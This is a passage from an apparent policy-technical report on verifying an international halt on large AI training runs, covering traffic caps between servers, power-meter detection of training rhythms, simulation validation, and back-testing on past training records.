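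Operators' existing meters are another weak point. The rack power supplies at Meta's site average their readings over one second, which is already too long for the facility-meter method, and the monitoring system samples them only every few seconds. The supplies also report more power than the racks use. Ardestani and colleagues corrected for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matched more accurate sensors that cover several racks. This correction makes estimates of total power more accurate, but it cannot restore a rhythm that the averaging has removed.

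### Traffic between servers

The amount of network traffic each server sends depends more on the size of the model than on the size of the cluster. In a common method of averaging gradients, each of N servers sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients at every step. This multiple rises from 1 with two servers to nearly 2 with thousands. A tester can therefore learn a lot about a large cluster's traffic from two servers, if they account for larger models and different step times.

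*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes such a test on four A100s, two in each server, linked by ordinary Ethernet. Fine-tuning two language models, the larger with 8 billion weights, produced average traffic of 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the most demanding permitted work, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second.

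A proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second is above the data rates of all the inference measured and far below those of training. An alarm set at this limit would reveal training, and a hard cap would slow training so much that a run could not finish in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for it or a separate, supervised route for the weights.

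Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to use little communication. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then combine their changes. Combining the changes every 500 steps reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150–200 megabytes a second.

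The DiLoCo run exceeded the proposed limit by a much smaller margin than ordinary training did. At 2 gigabytes a second, the original run would have needed about 5,000 seconds to send 10 terabytes. If the DiLoCo run took as long, it averaged about 20 megabytes a second, which is 20 times the limit. Ordinary training exceeded the limit by a factor of at least 2,000, though that figure may be high because the training software moved weights as well as gradients between the servers at every step.

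To show that the gap persists for large models, Sarbakysh and Moskvin worked through the traffic of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights:

- **Training:** The gradients take up 671 billion × 2 bytes, or 1.34 terabytes. A server sends and receives that amount at each step, so with 10-second steps the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second, or roughly 10^11.
- **Inference:** A group of 72 GPUs produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the traffic is 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second, or roughly 10^6.

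The difference is about 100,000-fold. The calculation also shows why a limit from a small test cannot be applied unchanged to a large cluster. Permitted text alone, at 1.4 megabytes a second, would exceed the 1-megabyte limit, which suited servers with two GPUs each. A limit per GPU, 0.5 megabytes a second in this experiment, would carry over better.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the limits of their experiment. Their monitoring software ran on the operator's machines, so an operator could easily falsify the readings. It sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. The models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs, while production services may spread a model over dozens. They also left out research experiments, which account for much of AI chip use, and did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, which a traffic limit may barely affect.

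### Where to set a cap

A traffic cap must obstruct training while leaving enough capacity for the busiest permitted service. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the company Lucid Computing for restricting traffic without reading it, divides a data centre into pods of 72 GPUs. Each pod may exchange at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second with the outside, averaged over a minute. A router that both sides have approved sends users' requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for an operator to pass intermediate results from one pod to another.

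For a pod of 72 GPUs, this cap is about 90 times the text traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated. Most of the difference allows for images in users' prompts and for networking overheads. Lucid Computing estimates that the busiest mix of permitted work would need 30–60 megabytes a second, so the cap leaves at least a twofold margin. A site that served only text could have a much tighter cap.

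The design is meant to prevent training of models much larger than those the pods serve. Lucid Computing considers a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for a current frontier model. Training it would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, and a pod's GPUs have 13.5 terabytes, so the model would have to span about 36 pods. All the data those pods constantly exchange would have to pass through the capped connections, which the company estimates would slow training by a factor of at least 350.

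That figure deserves caution because it comes from an AI-generated appendix whose headline claim is a slowdown of only 100-fold. The estimated slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap. It also assumes that the operator cannot choose which pods share a router. If the operator can, the slowdown might fall to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing has not yet built the system but plans to test a prototype against attackers.

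The cap does not protect against training inside a single pod. At Lucid Computing's assumed speed of 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second, one pod would need 11 years to reach 10^26 operations, but only 40 days to reach 10^24. Some proposals would set the limit at the lower figure. For example, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 draft agreement that would ban pretraining above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22. Under those terms, each pod would need a second tool to monitor training inside it.

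Low-communication training also makes it harder to choose a cap when a model fits in one pod. Rahman modelled training runs of 10^25 operations spread over many small sites and estimated hardware costs of about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit a second, but $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second. The modelled sites had roughly a tenth of the computing power of a Lucid Computing pod, so the costs do not apply directly to such pods. Still, they suggest that a cap loose enough for image-heavy services could be too loose to stop this kind of training.

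Developers are improving these methods for reasons unrelated to evasion, mainly to keep training going when hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training and matched its quality on models with up to 9 billion weights. Storing each number in the exchanged updates in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, while using 2 bits raised it by 32%. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second.

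This method also weakens two signals that verifiers rely on. It spreads the exchanges evenly over time, so an alarm would have to count the total volume over hours rather than look for spikes like those in the DiLoCo test. Its groups of chips also no longer run in step with one another. With eight equal groups, the combined power rhythm would typically be about a third as strong (1/√8) as in a fully synchronised cluster. The chips within each group still train together and exchange large amounts of data, so a verifier should place meters and traffic limits around units smaller than the groups an operator would want to use.

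Ansari reports a sceptical view that network restrictions are losing their value as distributed training improves. The 100,000-fold gap does provide less margin than it appears to, since exchanging updates less often and compressing them can each reduce traffic more than a hundredfold. But caps still force an operator to accept slower training or a less efficient method. They seem most useful as one barrier among several, reviewed whenever someone publishes a better low-communication method.

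### Testing at rising sizes

Testers can work up from small clusters to large ones, predicting the result at each size before they measure it. If they went straight from a test on eight chips to a forecast for 100,000, they would have no chance to discover a mistake in between. The most informative sizes are those at which new equipment enters the signal's path. The table uses the layout of Meta's site and assumes that its GPUs are spread evenly. The last column assumes that GB200s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

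| Level | GPUs, about | What testers can check for the first time | Operations in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined racks | 72 | Synchronised pauses across many chips | 2 × 10^20 |
| One main switchboard | 1,400 | Gradient exchange over the slower network, shared power limits | 4 × 10^21 |
| One data hall | 4,150 | Several switchboards under one job | 1 × 10^22 |
| One building | 16,600 | A building meter, with cooling and other equipment behind it | 5 × 10^22 |

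Even an hour of training across a whole building uses far fewer than 10^24 operations, so a limit on how many chips may train together is more likely to end the test series early than a limit on operations. Tests on complete sites also raise questions about permission and supervision.

Before each test, the developers would publish a predicted range for every important quantity, including power swing per chip, fluctuations during inference, traffic per server, and rates of detection and false alarms. An independent body should hold the predictions and make the measurements. The testers should also repeat the positive controls at every size to expose silent failures like those Kimpson found.

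A prediction is useful only if it could turn out wrong. Going from 1,400 to 4,150 chips should roughly triple the size of a synchronised rhythm but multiply independent fluctuations by only 1.7, so a predicted range that included both values could not show which rule applies. Scaling up in small steps also keeps prediction errors smaller. If the swing grows as N^a, where N is the number of chips, and the testers' estimate of a is off by 0.05, their prediction will be wrong by about 6% for the step to 4,150 chips, but by about 23% for a step from 1,400 to 83,000.

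If a result falls outside the published range, the series should stop, and states should not rely on the tool above the last size at which the prediction succeeded. The developers can then look for the cause and revise their model. Before testing moves to a larger size, the revised model has to predict a new result, preferably on a different cluster, and not just fit the failed test. This rule will sometimes delay a good tool because of a faulty meter, but without it developers could explain away every failed prediction.

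Meta's planners already work in a similar way. They projected the GB200's power use 6 to 12 months before the chips became available and set a limit of 960 watts per GPU. Measurements after installation showed they could safely raise it to 1,020 watts, about 6% more. Average power is easier to predict than a rhythm or a detection rate, but the example shows that forecasts for very large clusters can be specific enough to check.

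Testers can also reproduce some features of large sites on small clusters. They can install smoothing software on two racks, slow down the network or average the meter's readings. They can also imitate a huge cluster's failures. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half-hour, but 72 chips would have one only about every four weeks. Google's team added failures to runs on thousands of real chips to match the rate expected for more than a million. A verifier could do the same to find out whether frequent interruptions hide the cadence or cause false alarms.

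### What no small cluster can test

Very weak correlations between chips are invisible at small scale. A correlation of 0.0001 increases the total fluctuation of 100 chips by about 0.5%, which no tester would notice, but it more than triples the total fluctuation of 100,000 chips. Predictions could therefore all succeed up to several hundred chips and still be badly wrong for a full site. Recordings of inference at large sites could reveal this problem without any training, as long as those sites stay open.

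Small clusters also cannot run the largest services. A model that needs dozens of GPUs may exchange far more data between servers during ordinary inference than the small models tested so far. If a traffic cap limits data between servers that share such a model, it will obstruct permitted work. Operators can measure this too during a halt, but only on their production systems.

How much efficiency a state would lose by hiding training is harder to establish because it may change with the size of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that its method compares better with conventional training as models grow. Rahman likewise assumes that combining separately trained copies wastes less computation in larger models. A red team that tests only small models may therefore overestimate how much efficiency a state would lose through low-communication training.

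The evidence from real runs comes from much smaller scales than the one in question. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman identifies, Covenant-72B, had about 73 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of a 10^26 limit. Rahman's efficiency estimates come mainly from models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, and the simulations extend them to up to 250 times more copies. Both the verifier and the cheat would be extrapolating, but only the cheat could test the method, during a secret run, if the verifier obeys the halt.

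## Simulating the power signal of a data centre

Testers can simulate the power signal of a huge training run as often as they like without training a model. The facility-meter method of Kimpson and colleagues relies entirely on such simulated signals. They generate a site's power draw, pass it through a model of a meter, and measure how often a detector can distinguish training from inference. The result depends on separate models of training, inference and the meter, and some of these have stronger evidence behind them than others.

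### The model of training

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, developed the training model for another purpose. They wanted to know whether AI data centres could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. In their model, each training cycle lasts

T = 1 ÷ [f × (1 + ξ)]

where f is the run's usual cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, and ξ is a random deviation, typically about 10%, that changes with every cycle. Power stays high for 55–80% of the cycle and then drops by about 30%, with small random variations at both levels.

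Ko and Zhu based the simulated signal's cadence on reports that linked AI data centres to grid oscillations near one cycle a second, and the length of its high-power phase on studies of GPU use. They assumed that one large run takes 90% of a site's AI power, which they describe as an educated estimate. They could not compare the signal with facility measurements, because companies keep those private. Instead, they checked that it resembled published traces, and researchers from Amazon Web Services and Meta told them it matched their practical experience.

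Kimpson and colleagues' main change was to let the cadence drift away from its usual value and slowly return. In a real run, every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Their simulated site also runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together use the remaining 10% of the power.

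The simulation uses the power values of a single 850-watt accelerator board and treats the whole site as a scaled-up copy of it, so the number of chips is not a parameter. This shortcut is reasonable because the detector responds only to the relative sizes of the signals. But the simulation assumes that synchronised power swings add up across a large cluster, so it cannot test whether they do.

### The model of inference

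Ko and Zhu left inference out because they expected it to run intermittently on separate, lower-power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model:

power ÷ peak power = B + A × [1 + m × u(t)] × b(t) + pulses

B is the average load, set at half the peak. The term b(t) represents token generation. It is random noise spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second, and A sets its typical size at 40% of the peak. The term u(t) represents mixture-of-experts models, whose work per step varies because they use only some of their weights for each token. It makes the noise swell and fade over about five seconds, by an amount that m controls. The pulses represent prompt processing. Each lasts a tenth of a second, and they arrive at random, about one every 12 seconds.

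These features follow published descriptions of serving software, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of each feature themselves and have not checked the model against measured power. They made the noise large so that inference would be hard to distinguish from training.

Power probably varies far more in Kimpson and colleagues' model than at a real site. The typical variation in their model is roughly 80% of average power, because they simulate one copy of the service instead of many whose fluctuations partly cancel. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured the power of A100 and H100 servers running language models, then used the measurements to simulate a site with 240 servers. The typical variation was 58% of average power for a single server and 13% for the site.

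### The meter

The simulated meter averages the site's power over a short period, takes a reading and adds some noise. Averaging over τ seconds weakens a rhythm of f cycles a second to a fraction

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

of its original size. For a cadence of one cycle a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because each reading then covers exactly one high phase and one low phase.

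From these simulations, Kimpson and colleagues derived a minimum specification. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection of openly run training falls to 33%. The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter also must not suppress the cadence. Removing half of the signal near the cadence hardly changes detection, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the search band lowers it to 45–63%.

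At the limit of two readings a second, a meter can only represent rhythms of up to one cycle a second, so a cadence of 1.3 cycles a second shows up as a false image at 0.7. The simulated detector still raises an alarm, but only because it finds that image. A meter that filters out false images would remove the signal, and would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

Without the filter, unrelated signals can produce false images too. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, lists a real instability at one data centre that oscillated 14.7 times a second. A meter taking two unfiltered readings a second would show it as a rhythm of 0.7 cycles a second, in the middle of the range for training. Averaging each reading over half a second would shrink that image to about 4% of its unfiltered size, but a faster meter with a filter would be safer.

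Faster readings may not require new kinds of sensor. Ardestani and colleagues report that at Meta's site, the measuring chip in each rack's power supply passes on a reading every tenth of a second, and a second chip averages ten of them. The hardware seems able to meet the specification, although a verifier would still want a meter the operator does not control.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

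A simple detector looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. It detects 98% of simulated runs when the frequency is steady, but only 23% when it typically strays by 0.4 cycles a second, because the drift spreads the peak across nearby frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from submarine sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a frequency as it drifts.

The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how much of the variation in power falls into each of 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The result is a spectrogram, a grid that shows the strength of each band in each frame. The method gives each cell a contrast L, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the cell's strength and the median strength in the same frame.

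A path through the grid picks one band in each frame. The window's score V is that of the best possible path:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the band that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is 1. The first sum is higher when the path stays on strong rhythms. The second subtracts one point for each band the path moves between consecutive frames. Training scores well because its cadence stays strong and moves slowly across bands. Noise also has strong cells, but they are scattered across the grid, so a path that visits them all loses many points for its jumps.

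If a rhythm is ten times as strong as the median and stays in one band, the window scores 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. If the rhythm moves by one band in every frame, the score falls to about 1.3. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, so a steady rhythm has to be about 2.5 times the median to trigger the alarm. In one simulated inference window, the best path scored 0.73.

With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run conducted openly when drift was at most 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. Each figure comes from 200 simulated windows with training and 200 without. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that two of the 200 training-free windows exceeded it, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, or one to ten false alarms a day at each site. More simulated windows would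 give a more precise rate for this model of inference, but not for a real site.

The oversized inference noise may also make the simulation understate the false-alarm rate. The tracker compares each band with others in the same frame, so louder noise doesn't raise the score by itself. But it hides the faint rhythms of the small training and fine-tuning jobs that the site is allowed to run, which could otherwise cause false alarms. In the simulation, removing those jobs changes the detection rates by at most two percentage points.

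A real site would run many copies of a model to serve its users. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that, with about a thousand independent copies, a single fine-tuning job using 1.25% of the site's power could trigger an alarm. A site with 100,000 chips could hold 12,500 copies if each copy used eight chips. If the halt permits fine-tuning, the simulated false-alarm rate may therefore be much too low.

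### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector and changes the training schedule to evade it. They tried eight general strategies at 46 settings in total. The tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of those settings.

| Strategy, at its most effective setting | Windows hidden | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between cycles | 24% | The run takes 159% longer |
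| Uneven amounts of work per cycle, first version | 55% | 267% more compute to reach the same result |
| Uneven amounts of work per cycle, second version | 73% | 93% more compute to reach the same result |
| The six other strategies | At most 3% | Measured for only two of the six |

Uneven work takes more compute because the model learns less from each token when the batches differ greatly in size, though the chips run just as fast. At 93% more compute, a three-month run would take almost six months. Kimpson and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for the honest and the hidden run, but this reduced the extra compute only to 81%.

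They measured this overhead on one A100 by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, more than a billion times fewer than a 10^26 run. They also used an existing theory of batch size to predict the overhead of the first version. The theory predicted 163% for their small model, but they measured 267%. Across the range of conditions they considered, its predictions run from 53% to 184%. The overhead at frontier scale could therefore be much lower or higher, and nobody can measure it at that scale during a halt.

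The tracker still caught every window when the simulated operator reduced the hidden run's share of the site's power to as little as 20%. However, the freed power went to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own, so the tracker may have been responding to those jobs. A more demanding test would give that power to inference and combine the operator's strategies, which Kimpson and colleagues tested only one at a time.

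### From window scores to a verdict on a run

A banned run lasts for weeks, so an operator who hides 73% of five-minute windows still leaves many that a verifier could flag. But honest sites also produce a few high scores every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which adds up the evidence as it arrives and can stop at any time.

For each new window, the test counts how many of 5,000 simulated training-free windows scored at least as high. This gives a p-value, the chance of such a high score without training, which the test converts into a betting factor e:

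p = (1 + number scoring at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35. Five consecutive windows at the 1% level would therefore trigger an alarm after 25 minutes, and two that outscore all 5,000 would trigger one after ten.

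The test works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the site is honest. If the claim is true, each bet multiplies the verifier's money by a factor that averages no more than 1, so the verifier cannot expect to profit. A gambler who starts with one dollar and places only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 dollars. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 0.1% no matter when the verifier stops. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

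The guarantee holds only if the scores of successive windows are independent on an honest site. A permitted fine-tuning job that runs for a week could raise every score during that week, and the test would count each window as independent evidence. A verifier would have to calibrate the test on long recordings from the site.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 200 simulated day-long runs for each version of the uneven-work strategy. The test caught every run of the first version within six hours. It caught 44% of the second version's runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few more, because the evidence does not grow on average in 25 of those 200 runs.

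The 87% is an average over cadences drawn at random, and the runs that went undetected had cadences in one part of the range. An operator who knows the detector would not choose a cadence at random, so the worst-case detection rate could be far lower. A better detector might recover some of the loss. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of following only the best one, raised detection of single windows from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second.

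### Ordinary loads that imitate training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, and other work can have one too. To test this, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- a run that computes its weight updates and then discards them
- a program that computes gradients but never updates the weights
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
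- inference with requests that arrive in regular bursts.

They scored these loads with three classifiers, two of which combined the tracker's score with other measurements of the signal. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training.

No power-based detector could do better on the run that discards its updates, since the chips do the same work in the same order as in training. The other results follow partly from how Kimpson and colleagues constructed the simulated loads. For example, they made the gradient-only load by taking their training model and making the drop in power shallower. The simulation therefore shows what happens if such loads exist at a site, but not how common they are or how closely real ones resemble training.

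Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing from a data-centre research firm, reports that inference does not create power patterns like those of training, which is mildly reassuring. Even so, a verifier would need a way to resolve alarms from unusual but innocent loads. Kimpson and colleagues suggest cataloguing the rhythms that each data centre's own equipment produces, as gravitational-wave observatories do with theirs. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile this list, and an operator who knew it could change a hidden run's cadence to match a listed rhythm.

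### Energy storage

A battery between the chips and the meter can flatten the rhythm in the power signal by charging when the chips pause and discharging while they compute. Kimpson and colleagues simulated partial smoothing, but not a battery large enough to remove the rhythm.

Such a store would not need to hold much energy. If an H100's power swings by 560 watts once a second and it computes for two-thirds of each cycle, the store has to absorb and return about 125 joules per chip per cycle. For 100,000 chips, that is about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. But the store would have to charge at about 37 megawatts and withstand 2.6 million cycles a month. The cost would therefore come mainly from power electronics, wear and energy losses, and training would not slow down.

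Kimpson and colleagues point out that, besides metering the chips' side of the store, the verifier could meter the store itself, since it has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. Either meter works well if the store serves a whole building. But *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares possible locations and recommends putting storage inside each rack, where it protects the most equipment from the power swings. With 72 GPUs in every two racks, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have almost 2,800 racks, and the verifier might need a meter in each.

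Choukse and colleagues also describe a smoothing feature built into GB200 chips, which keeps their power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation based on a real training trace, setting the floor at 90% of the maximum increased energy use by 10.5%. Moving the meter closer to the chips does not get around this smoothing, just as it does not get around Meta's filler work. A simulator for treaty use should therefore include smoothing as a normal condition, whereas Ko and Zhu deliberately modelled sites without it.

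### How far to trust the simulation

Some of these conclusions do not depend on the details of the workload models, and simulation is a cheap and reliable way to reach them. A meter that averages over a full second cannot show a rhythm of one cycle a second, whatever the chips are doing. A test for a fixed frequency will work poorly on a drifting one. If a detector fails in a simulation that favours it, developers can drop it without building any equipment.

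The 96% detection rate, by contrast, depends on how different the two workload models are. Kimpson and colleagues reasoned that busy inference should have no regular cycle, built a model without one, and found that the tracker could distinguish it from training. Their reasoning may well be correct, but the simulation cannot confirm it because the model assumes it. An idealised test given the average spectrum of both kinds of signal detected every training run, and the three classifiers separated training from inference perfectly. The two are rarely so clearly separated in real recordings, even from a single chip, which suggests that the simulated problem is too easy.

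The training model also differs from production measurements in ways that could make real training easier or harder to detect. In the large training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, power fell almost to idle during communication, so real training may be easier to detect than simulated training. But some large jobs have cycles longer than about 3.3 seconds, the longest the tracker searches for. Uptime Institute, for example, describes large steps in power every few seconds.

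Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could extend the band to lower frequencies by using longer frames. For a ten-second cycle, frames would need to be ten times as long to contain the same number of cycles, so a window with the same number of frames would last 50 minutes instead of five. That is still short compared with a run of several weeks. However, slow changes in cooling and user demand would matter more at these frequencies, and the published detection rates do not cover them.

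### Checks that would make the simulator credible

**Testers could measure power at the chips and at the meter simultaneously.** This would check Kimpson and colleagues' assumption that the power supplies and cables pass the signal on unchanged. A program would raise and lower the chips' power in a known pattern, and comparing the pattern at both ends would show which frequencies the equipment weakens. Such a program trains nothing, so a halt could permit it on a whole site. Choukse and colleagues ran one on GB200 chips to test their smoothing feature. Ardestani and colleagues made a related comparison, checking a rack's own readings against an oscilloscope connected to its power input.

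**Simulated inference should be compared with recordings it was not fitted to.** Wilkins and colleagues recorded the power draw of seven language models under seven levels of demand, repeated each recording five times, and set aside 15% of the traces for testing. They scored the simulated traces on total energy, the distribution of power levels, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal resembles itself a short time later.

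For conventional models, the average energy error was below 5%, and the simulation reproduced at least 96% of the pattern in the autocorrelation. The simulation was much less accurate for the two mixture-of-experts models, with energy errors of about 11% and autocorrelation scores of 58% and 21%. This matters for verification because the tracker depends on how the signal repeats over time, and many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design. A simulator could predict a site's energy use accurately and still be unreliable for detecting training.

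Wilkins and colleagues also tested a simpler simulator with fixed power levels for each phase of inference. It seemed plausible, but its energy error was 14%, compared with 6% for their own simulator on the same servers. They warn that random errors average out over many servers while systematic ones do not. Their evidence covers only single servers, because they had no measurements from a whole site to compare with the simulated one.

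Researchers could start part of this work now, using existing data. Wilkins and colleagues took a reading every quarter of a second, fast enough for the tracker's search band. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) offers an open dataset of detailed GPU power traces from inference and fine-tuning. Researchers could add up many such traces, run the tracker on the total and count the false alarms. If inference continues during a halt, they could then repeat the test with meters at full-sized sites.

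**Testers should vary every assumption, including those about inference.** Kimpson and colleagues varied the meter, the drift and the hiding strategies, but kept the settings of their inference model fixed. Testers could next add a regular rhythm to the simulated inference, strengthen it until false alarms become intolerable, and then look for rhythms of that strength in real recordings. They should also vary the number of copies of the service, the share of permitted fine-tuning, the depth of the power drop and the length of the training cycle. Some settings are harmful only when combined, so the final figure should come from the worst plausible combination.

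Researchers could record the power draw of ordinary loads that might be mistaken for training. The most important are servers that only process prompts, overnight evaluation jobs, scientific programs with regular cycles, and cooling and power equipment, all of which are legal during a halt. The recordings would replace loads that Kimpson and colleagues derived from their own models, and would show how many false alarms an inspector would have to investigate at a typical site.

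These checks could validate the inference and meter models without a large training run. The model of large-scale training still needs measurements from real runs. Unless states exempt new runs from the halt, those measurements have to come from recordings that operators made before it.

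## Using records of past training runs

Some developers have kept logs and sensor readings from past training runs of large models. A back-test runs a new verification tool on these records as if the tool had been monitoring the site at the time. It requires no new training, and it exposes the tool to real faults, restarts and changes of settings, which simulations tend to leave out. How much a back-test can establish depends on what was measured during the original run.

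### What the surviving records contain

The largest training runs have the least detailed public records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. It gives the model's size, the batch sizes and the number of interruptions (47 planned and 419 unexpected), but no series of power readings, only the observation that power could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. Meta's engineers also recorded every exchange of data between chips, but in a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries.

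Medium-sized clusters have better records, but the readings are infrequent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the pretraining of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 B200s. The pretraining lasted months, but the detailed telemetry covers only 55 days, with a reading every 30 seconds. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) presents Acme, a public six-month trace from 4,704 A100s with a reading every 15 seconds. The researchers inferred each job's type from its name and the division that ran it.

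Readings taken at short intervals come from small systems. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) presents readings from a cluster with 448 V100s, an older data-centre chip. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) labels 3,430 of that cluster's jobs by model design. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran standard training, fine-tuning and inference jobs on up to 64 H100s and released the power traces. The runs in *LLM-PowerTrace* mostly used one to four GPUs each.

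| Record | Chips | Time between readings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | No power series | Model, batch sizes, causes of interruptions |
| Acme | 4,704 A100s | 15 seconds | Job type, inferred; no user-facing services |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 30 seconds | One model's pretraining, with phases inferred |
| MIT Supercloud | 448 V100s | 0.1 seconds | 3,430 jobs, all training |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Up to 64 H100s | 0.1 seconds | Known training, fine-tuning and inference jobs |
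| *LLM-PowerTrace* | Usually one to four, several types | 0.1 seconds | 1,788 fine-tuning and 405 inference runs, with full settings |

A facility-meter tool needs records that combine thousands of chips with several power readings a second, and none of these does. Acme comes closest in one respect, because its compilers profiled one GPU every millisecond during a run on 2,048 GPUs, but a single chip's activity does not show how the power of all 2,048 adds up.

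POLCA, a 2023 study of power use in cloud data centres, measured single GPUs, servers and whole rows of racks. According to Vercellino and colleagues, it found that operators could safely add only about 3% more equipment to a training cluster's power supply, because the chips peak together, but about 21% more to an inference cluster's. This supports the idea that power swings add up in training but partly cancel in inference. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) explains that POLCA also proposed capping power and chip frequency at inference sites, so inference records may look different after an operator adopts such controls.

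Companies may hold much better data. Vercellino and colleagues report that large cloud operators rarely disclose their loads, which the operators consider commercially sensitive. The one industry trace of large-scale training that the researchers discuss lasts a few minutes and gives only relative power. The researchers add that firms renting out data-centre space often can't see the power use of individual racks or servers, so at some sites a useful record may never have existed.

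### What a 15-minute reading can show

Electricity companies hold records that the operator does not control, but the readings are usually far apart in time. Suppose a utility's meter records the energy a site uses every 15 minutes. A training run draws 100 megawatts while its chips compute and 70 while they exchange gradients, and computing takes up two-thirds of each one-second cycle. The average is 90 megawatts, so each reading is 22,500 kilowatt-hours and does not show the cycle.

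Each 15-minute reading covers 900 cycles. The rhythm has no effect on the reading if the cycles line up exactly with the 15 minutes. Otherwise, the leftover part of a cycle changes the reading by at most about 2 kilowatt-hours, or less than 0.01%, while a meter accurate to 0.5% could be wrong by 112 kilowatt-hours. No later analysis can recover the rhythm, because steady work averaging 90 megawatts would produce the same readings.

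The readings show the total load, which would reveal activity at a site its operator had declared idle. They may also show when thousands of chips stop together, which can happen because one failed chip can halt an entire training job. Reloading the saved state of Solar Open took a median of 31 minutes, long enough to lower two or three consecutive readings. Llama 3's interruptions were shorter. Meta spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training, so the 466 interruptions lost it less than 17 minutes each on average. But even a ten-minute stop that cut a site's power from 90 to 20 megawatts would halve a 15-minute reading.

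Repeated stops like these would be a reason to ask questions, but they would not prove that a site was training. Maintenance can also stop many chips at once, and other jobs in the building may hide a stop by using the spare power. The number of stops is also an unreliable guide to the number of chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs for the model BLOOM, and more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs for Meta's OPT. OPT's rate per chip was about five times as high, partly because its count included other kinds of fault.

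Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current at points on the grid, are much faster, typically reporting tens of times a second. If one was installed near a site, a verifier should ask the grid operator for its recordings as well as the billing data.

### Checking assumptions against published settings

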